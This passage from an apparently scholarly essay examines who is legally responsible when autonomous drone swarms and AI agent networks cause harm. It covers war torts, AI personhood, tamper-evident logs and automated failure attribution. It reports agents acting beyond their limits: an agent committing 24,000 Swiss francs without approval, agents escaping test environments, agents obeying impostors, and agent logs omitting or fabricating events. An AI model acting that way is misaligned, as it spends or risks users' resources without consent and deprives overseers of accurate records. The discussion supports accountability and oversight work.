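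The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. In October 2015, a US gunship killed 42 people there. Military investigators found that the people involved had not known it was a hospital. The US military disciplined 16 of them, with penalties ranging from reprimands to removal from command, and brought no criminal charges. The investigators could examine a chain of human errors and equipment failures without having to prove one person guilty, and an inquiry into a swarm would have to do the same. But the military was judging itself, and Médecins Sans Frontières demanded an independent investigation.

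An officer who loses a command without having been at fault suffers an injustice, though a much smaller one than going to prison. Kraska's approach would give the victims in case A someone who is accountable for the attack, but the owners in case C have no superiors to answer to.

### State responsibility as it stands

Under the existing law of State responsibility, a claimant does not have to identify the soldier who committed a breach. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that military AI raises no unique issues for State responsibility, although it may cause difficulties for individual responsibility. Crootof agrees that an autonomous weapon's conduct counts as that of the State that fields it, whether the weapon is more like a gun or a soldier. That State must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying for what it cannot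 restore, and, if necessary, acknowledging the breach or apologizing.

This works even when a swarm has no leader, because nobody has to identify which drone or officer made the decision. It may also work for a swarm run by allied States, because if several States are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured State can pursue any of them, as long as it does not recover more than its loss.

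Two limits remain. First, there must be a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is one. Miller thinks the stray bomb in his example probably does not violate the law of war. Second, the conduct must be attributable to a State, and the private owners in case C do not act for any government. An injured country might argue that another country knowingly let people use its territory to cause the harm. The International Court of Justice held this unlawful in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, but the injured country would have to show that the other government knew.

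Enforcement is weak as well. In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorized the attack despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault.

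### War torts

Crootof infers from this case that States may be more willing to accept responsibility if doing so does not brand them as criminals. The United States had offered the families compensation soon after the disaster, but it resisted Iran's description of the disaster as a crime and a massacre. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, it also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq.

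She therefore proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a State must pay whether or not any individual is guilty. An act could be both a war tort and a war crime. For autonomous weapons, she recommends strict liability, with a defence if the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. She argues that it will be nearly impossible to prove that someone was careless in designing or using such a weapon, and that these weapons are dangerous however carefully an army uses them.

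Strict liability also affects how often an army uses a weapon. Suppose that each swarm mission has a 1-in-500 chance of a mistaken attack that causes $10 million in losses. If the State pays only for carelessness, a careful army pays nothing, however many missions it flies. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $20,000 a mission, so it has a reason not to fly missions that are worth less to it than $20,000.

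One objection is that a rich State may treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and she would keep prosecutions for people who act intentionally or recklessly. War torts place little burden on individuals, since taxpayers fund the payments and nobody goes to prison without fault. CIS India's *Legal and Policy Implications of Autonomous Weapons Systems* pairs war torts with a duty of diligence. This combination is sensible because the families would receive money and a negligent commander could still face trial.

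War torts work as well for a leaderless swarm as for a single missile. However, the 2016 proposal covers only serious violations. In case A, if a court found that the swarm's mistake was reasonable and so not a violation, the medics' families would receive nothing. In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians suffer it, and argues for an international remedy.

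### Reading human fault from what an agent does

For private companies and owners, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes letting courts use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care that people took. A court would then graph how the people, companies and agents influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

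In one example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. It creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and the bots cannot be defendants, so everyone who could be held responsible can argue that the software acted independently. With the graph, the court would be able to trace the copying back to whoever gave CreatorBot the power to create other agents and failed to restrict what they could copy.

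The approach supplies evidence of fault without requiring a new kind of defendant, and it can represent a group with no leader. But the proxies for intent and foresight work poorly for emergent harm. The swarm in case A was pursuing air-defence vehicles and predicted no harm to medics, so the only evidence of human fault is in its safeguards and composition rule. It could also be unfair for a criminal court to attribute a machine's apparent aim to an engineer who never had it.

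In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) looks for the point at which an agent departed from what its user had authorized. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together, but does not consider AI a partner in the legal sense. In one real case from the paper, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

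For such a case, Yao would have a court use the log to check whether a person set the overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but he had never approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would instead hold liable the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments unchecked. If an agent drops the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

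This is a fair way to choose between a user and a developer. It is less useful for groups of agents, and Yao expects the evidence to become more complicated as agents delegate to one another. In case C, each owner set a legitimate goal, each request served that goal, the agent had permission to send the request, and no single request looked risky. A court could read every log without finding a step where something went wrong.

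### Making the agent a legal person

Courts could also treat the agent itself as a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent might be open to lawsuits without having the right to vote. This approach does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious or rational enough to be a person. Companies already have their own sets of rights and duties, and New Zealand gave one to the Whanganui River in 2017.

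The main case Leibo and colleagues consider is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be nobody to sue. Ships posed a similar problem when their owners were far away or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law let courts arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

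Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI personhood. The best-known objection to AI personhood is that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. They cited the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up with its own legal personality. It collapsed in 1985 with large debts, and British judges held that its creditors could not recover them from the governments. A company could use an AI agent to avoid liability in the same way. If the agent were the only party liable for $10 million of damage and had $50,000 in its account, the victims would lose $9.95 million and the company would keep its profits.

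Granting an AI agent legal personhood does not have to shield its owner from liability. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that can be adjusted. On that view, a legislature could make the agent liable in addition to its owner, and could refuse to register an agent without enough capital or insurance. Roman law had a comparable arrangement for enslaved people, who could not be parties to a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang recount that a master who let a slave manage a fund was liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund, and for the full amount if he had ordered the transaction.

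The reply succeeds, but it leaves little need for legal personhood. If the owner is known and remains liable, victims need money from the owner or an insurer, and a legislature can require insurance without making the agent a legal person. Personhood matters mainly when the agent has no owner or nobody can find the owner. Even then, the comparison with ships is imperfect. Arresting a ship puts pressure on whoever wants it back because the ship is valuable and unique. But somebody may be able to restart a copy of an arrested agent within minutes, and the software may be worth nothing at auction.

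Making each agent in case C a legal person would not help the families much, since each one contributed almost nothing to the failure. The network would be a more useful defendant, but it has no property. A legislature could change that by requiring every agent to pay into a common fund before it connects. If 5,000 agents each paid $1,000, the fund would hold $5 million, enough to compensate one family that lost $3 million but not two. Careful owners would pay for careless ones, as careful drivers do through insurance premiums.

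## Records, identity and design that make responsibility traceable

Whoever runs a common fund for agents would need to know whose agents caused the harm before charging careless owners more. A court needs more evidence, which may cover who controlled the agents, what that person knew, what they did about it and whether their failure caused the harm, depending on the charge or claim. Engineers can design a system in advance to provide much of this evidence.

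| Measure | Legal element | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Log of operators' commands and the group's response | Control | The drones became more cautious after the commander tightened their rule |
| Log of what each agent received, sent and did | Knowledge, causation | A warning reached a manager two days before the deletion |
| Identifier that ties an agent to an owner | Control, causation | One firm's agents sent 1,500 requests a minute |
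| Automated search for the agent that failed | Causation | The checking agents had stopped checking |
| List of what each agent and person undertook to do | Measures taken | A manager had undertaken to test the fleet weekly and never did |
| Commander's directive, written before the mission | Knowledge, measures taken | He knew about a failed exercise and set no limits |
| Human approval built into the composition rule | Control | An officer could have refused the attack |
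| Limit on delegation between agents | Measures taken | The company had barred listing agents from passing on a power to delete |
| Legal review of the composition rule | Knowledge | The reviewer had warned that one drone's mistake could spread |

Command responsibility also requires an underlying crime. None of the measures in the table meets this requirement, because better evidence does not give a drone the guilty mind needed for a crime.

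### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A useful log records what each agent received, because Srinivasan's work on handoffs suggests that a court cannot divide fault between agents without knowing what passed between them. The log also has to be trustworthy, because the company that keeps it may be the defendant.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes a common safeguard called a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry's hash is computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 41 in case B records that a checking agent approved a file it had never opened. If an employee later rewrites the entry, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the entry no longer matches its hash.

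The employee could also recompute every later hash so that the altered log looks intact. To catch this, someone outside the company needs a hash copied before the alteration to compare with the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and notes that a related kind of log already operates at internet scale.

Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. A hash chain can reveal changes to existing entries, but not events that were never recorded. In case B, a client could keep the outside log. In case C, the prescription service may already have one, since it receives every request.

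An authentic log is better evidence that something happened than that it did not. If a company claims that its agents never deleted files without approval, a single entry recording such a deletion would disprove the claim, but the company's own entries cannot prove it, even if they form an unbroken chain.

These logs can also contain medical records and other private data. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of an old entry and still keep proof of the agent's request and the system's decision. But investigators can't read what the agent received once the contents are erased, so the company should keep them at least until the deadline for patients to sue has passed.

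According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A fleet of agents that clears storage space may not even count as high-risk.

### When the log is right and the world is wrong

In his Lieber Institute article, Burak Oktenli calls a tamper-evident record a baseline requirement for any autonomous weapon. He wants it to show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what that conclusion was based on, when each step happened, and whether the system switched between conclusions before settling on one. In case A, this would let investigators trace the first doubtful identification from drone to drone.

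But he argues that such a record is not sufficient. Two swarms could each log that 12 drones identified an air-defence vehicle with 95% confidence, when one had found such a vehicle and the other had mistaken an ambulance for one after an enemy spent weeks distorting the data its drones share. The logs could be identical, and both would pass every test for tampering.

Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate obligation, and wants records to show where the data came from. Investigators would also need evidence that did not pass through the swarm, such as a satellite photograph or the medical unit's own record of its route. The source of the data also bears on what the commander knew. A consistent log supports his claim that he was deceived, but a prosecutor could ask why he relied on data that nobody had checked for months.

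### Whose agent it was

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that proving a record is intact and existed at a certain time does not establish identity, authorization or accountability, which require separate controls. One such control is an identifier that ties each agent to an owner, as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper.

Shapira and colleagues found that their agents were vulnerable to people posing as owners, and warned against confusing displayed identity with verified authority. An identifier that uses a secret cryptographic key is stronger than a displayed name because an impostor does not have the key. Common standards are still at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, made agent identity and authorization priorities of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

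In case C, identifiers would help the families find the firm whose agents sent 1,500 requests a minute. Without them, those agents might appear unrelated. Control of agents may be similarly concentrated in many networks. On Moltbook, for example, the claimed number of agents came to about 88 for each human account. Identifiers would also spare claimants the difficulty of proving that a particular defendant's agents took part.

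Identifiers would not make anyone the network's superior or show that an owner had been careless. If the remaining 3,500 requests a minute came from thousands of owners, the families would have a long list of owners in several countries, each responsible for a trivial share. An identifier also leads to the owner even if somebody else prompted the agent, so a hidden leader could work through other people's agents without appearing on the list.

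### Finding the agent that caused the failure

People cannot read a million messages a day, so researchers are building programs for automated failure attribution, which search the log of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The paper's dataset contains 220 naturally occurring failures from three agent systems, and experts labeled each one.

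*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes one of the newest methods. Its program learns from labelled failures what a decisive mistake tends to look like, scores every entry in a new log by its wording, and picks the entry with the highest score. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead improves a small language model and the software around it together. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of how each agent's output affected later ones, then work backwards from the failure.

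| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that researchers injected | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Su and colleagues | Natural failures | 70.8% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | Natural failures | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | Natural failures | 54% | 17% |
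| Bakish and colleagues | Older benchmark, automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Older benchmark, hand-designed teams | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The natural failures all come from the collection by Chen and colleagues, whose own program was given the correct answer to each task. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the highest step score on these failures was 38.4%, from a model trained differently.

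The 88.5% in the first row is much less impressive than it looks. It comes from a test set that *Who&When Pro* (2026) built by replaying successful runs up to a certain point and then inserting one error. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when they hid the task and masked the content words, so it may partly be recognizing the style of an inserted error. On agent systems outside its training data, it found the step with the error in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%. For this reason, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every score with a simple guess based on position.

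Programs identify the agent responsible for a failure more often than the step where it went wrong. In one test reported in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a language model named the right agent in 59.8% of runs but the right step in only 6.9%, and it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A court should be careful with such results, because it needs the right reason to decide whether better testing would have prevented the harm.

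The comparison between full records and records of outputs alone is the best evidence for logging what agents receive. In an older set of 184 failures for which only outputs were recorded, Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of cases. Rerunning the system to test possible explanations also raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept that it started by writing code. Checking the log cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the agent should have done.

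Even the definition of the decisive step involves a judgment about duties. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, when one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch, the blame goes to the agent that failed to catch it, which in case B would be the checking agents. That rule is sensible for engineers deciding what to repair, but a court would have to decide for itself whether the people behind the listing agents were also at fault.

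These programs are therefore useful for finding leads but weak as proof. On another set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method included the correct step in its top three choices 77.8% of the time, which could save an investigator a lot of reading. But teams in the older benchmark averaged only four to six agents, and the usual test assumes that one step went wrong, which may not be true of emergent harm.

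### Writing down what each agent promised

Investigators could judge an agent's conduct more easily if someone had recorded beforehand what it was supposed to do. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) responds to recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. He applies promise theory, which treats every person and program as an independent party that can promise only its own behaviour. A promise can be any signal of what something will do, including the shape of a door handle, which signals that it will open the door.

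In case B, the company could record that listing agents will list only files that nobody has opened for a year, checking agents will consult the access records, and deleting agents will delete only files a checker has confirmed. After the disaster, investigators could see from the log that the listers and checkers, but not the deleters, had broken their promises. They could then ask who was responsible for the listers and checkers, and whether that person had ever tested them.

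The theory's more controversial part, the Downstream Principle, makes whoever receives something responsible for accepting it. If a language model recommends deleting a file and an agent does so, the agent is responsible for following the recommendation, and Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent. In case C, each agent would be responsible for adopting the tip about resending requests, and the prescription service for accepting the resulting flood of requests. This fits the earlier conclusion that the families' strongest claim may be against the service.

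The principle would be unfair as a general rule of law, though. Burgess compares the receiver to someone who can choose whether to catch a ball, but the patients in cases B and C are like bystanders hit by the ball, who have no such choice. Burgess presents the theory as a way to trace causes and leaves each society to decide what justice requires. He also expects that tracing will more often lead to a compromise among several parties than to a single culprit, and accepts that a chain of responsibility through many agents may have no single end.

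### Decisions made before the mission

A commander can make similar promises. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for anyone to supervise as they operate. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

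The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a fast swarm so that people could follow each decision, or speed it up for a submarine drone whose journey takes weeks. The directive would then list the missions and limits the commander has authorized, his goals, the risks he accepts and the records the system must keep. It would also distinguish the behaviour the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorized.

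In case A, this could be much better evidence of knowledge than guesses about what the commander must have heard. If the directive mentions an exercise in which the swarm attacked dummy ambulances, and he launched it near a hospital under the same rule, it would help to convict him. It would support his defence if it shows that he confined the swarm to an area where he had good reason to expect no medical vehicles. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should also have to understand the directives of those below them, which would make it harder for a general to claim ignorance.

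A commander's signature does less to establish responsibility if the commander had only part of the relevant information. Devitt argues that someone in that position did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. Devitt also cites extensive evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and planners cannot foresee every situation.

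Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and will not change its mind about the agreement. This is less reassuring for a decentralized group, because the swarm might do something nobody foresaw even if every drone follows the directive. Devitt accepts that a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour. It would still be good evidence of what the commander considered and decided.

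### Choosing where a person decides

Logs and directives cannot record a human decision if the system's design never required one. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits cannot restore accountability once agents are autonomous enough. Designers can instead change how much the agents decide on their own.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires States to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Oktenli wants this review to cover the composition rule, and says the reviewer should be able to state, before the swarm flies, when a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation. If case A's swarm attacks whenever 12 of its 20 drones agree, the last human judgment comes at launch. The reviewer could allow this rule only in areas without civilians or medical units, or require a named officer to approve each target after the 12 drones have agreed. The review would have to cover every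 rule the operator can select, or he could switch to one that no lawyer had examined.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, divide the human role among three groups. System architects write the underlying logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors can halt or overrule the system. People would have to approve each target, and a continuous archive would record what the system and its operators did. Annett and Giordano accept that this takes time, but argue that the delay allows better judgment. The delay would matter little in case B, where the deletions could wait until the next day. In case A, the drones might lose their target or be shot down during the delay.

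Designers can also limit delegation between agents. If every agent may pass work to three others, a single instruction can reach 363 more agents in five rounds of delegation, but only 12 in two. A system can prevent agents from passing on powers they lack, so that an agent permitted only to list files cannot authorize another to delete them. If an agent then deletes a file without permission, investigators can look for the person who granted too much power or the engineer who failed to enforce the limit.

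Such limits do not stop agents from influencing one another in other ways. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a stranger was steering an agent named Ash through a document, and Ash gave another agent the link without delegating any task. The agents in case C also delegated no tasks and only shared advice.

### When the named person cannot intervene

A design that names a responsible human can create a scapegoat. Suppose case A's swarm must wait for approval from an officer who has five seconds to decide. His screen shows only that 12 drones have found an air-defence vehicle, and his superiors complain whenever he refuses. He approves the attack without knowing that the targets are ambulances, and the log permanently records his name.

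Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane and well-meaning soldier whose minor role in a complex system has left him without the awareness or ability to act responsibly, and does not hold him responsible. Another term for his position is a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Burgess also thinks it is too simple to look for a human scapegoat when there may be no traceable cause connecting a machine's decision to any particular person.

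The objection holds for this officer, and good records could make his position worse. A tamper-evident log is strong evidence that he pressed the button but no evidence that he had a real choice. Criminal law gives him some protection, because he may have lacked effective control and probably lacked the necessary guilty mind, but he has less protection against losing his job.

An army could test whether an officer uses judgment when approving targets by mixing 40 false targets in with genuine ones during exercises. If he stops 38 of the false targets without refusing most of the genuine ones, he is using judgment. If he stops only two, his approval is a formality, and the army should keep that result with the log as evidence against whoever left the post unchanged. A company could run the same test on an employee who approves deletions by adding files that clients still use to the deletion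 requests.

It is fairer to name people for decisions they are able to make. The official who approved the composition rule may have had months to study it, access to the test results and the power to reject it. A disciplinary rule or an offence of failing to supervise could apply to him, even though this role does not make him the swarm's superior.

In case C, no such official exists, because nobody approved the way the agents combine. A regulator could require the network's host to appoint a responsible person, but this would only give the families someone to blame unless that person could also slow the agents' requests or disconnect them.
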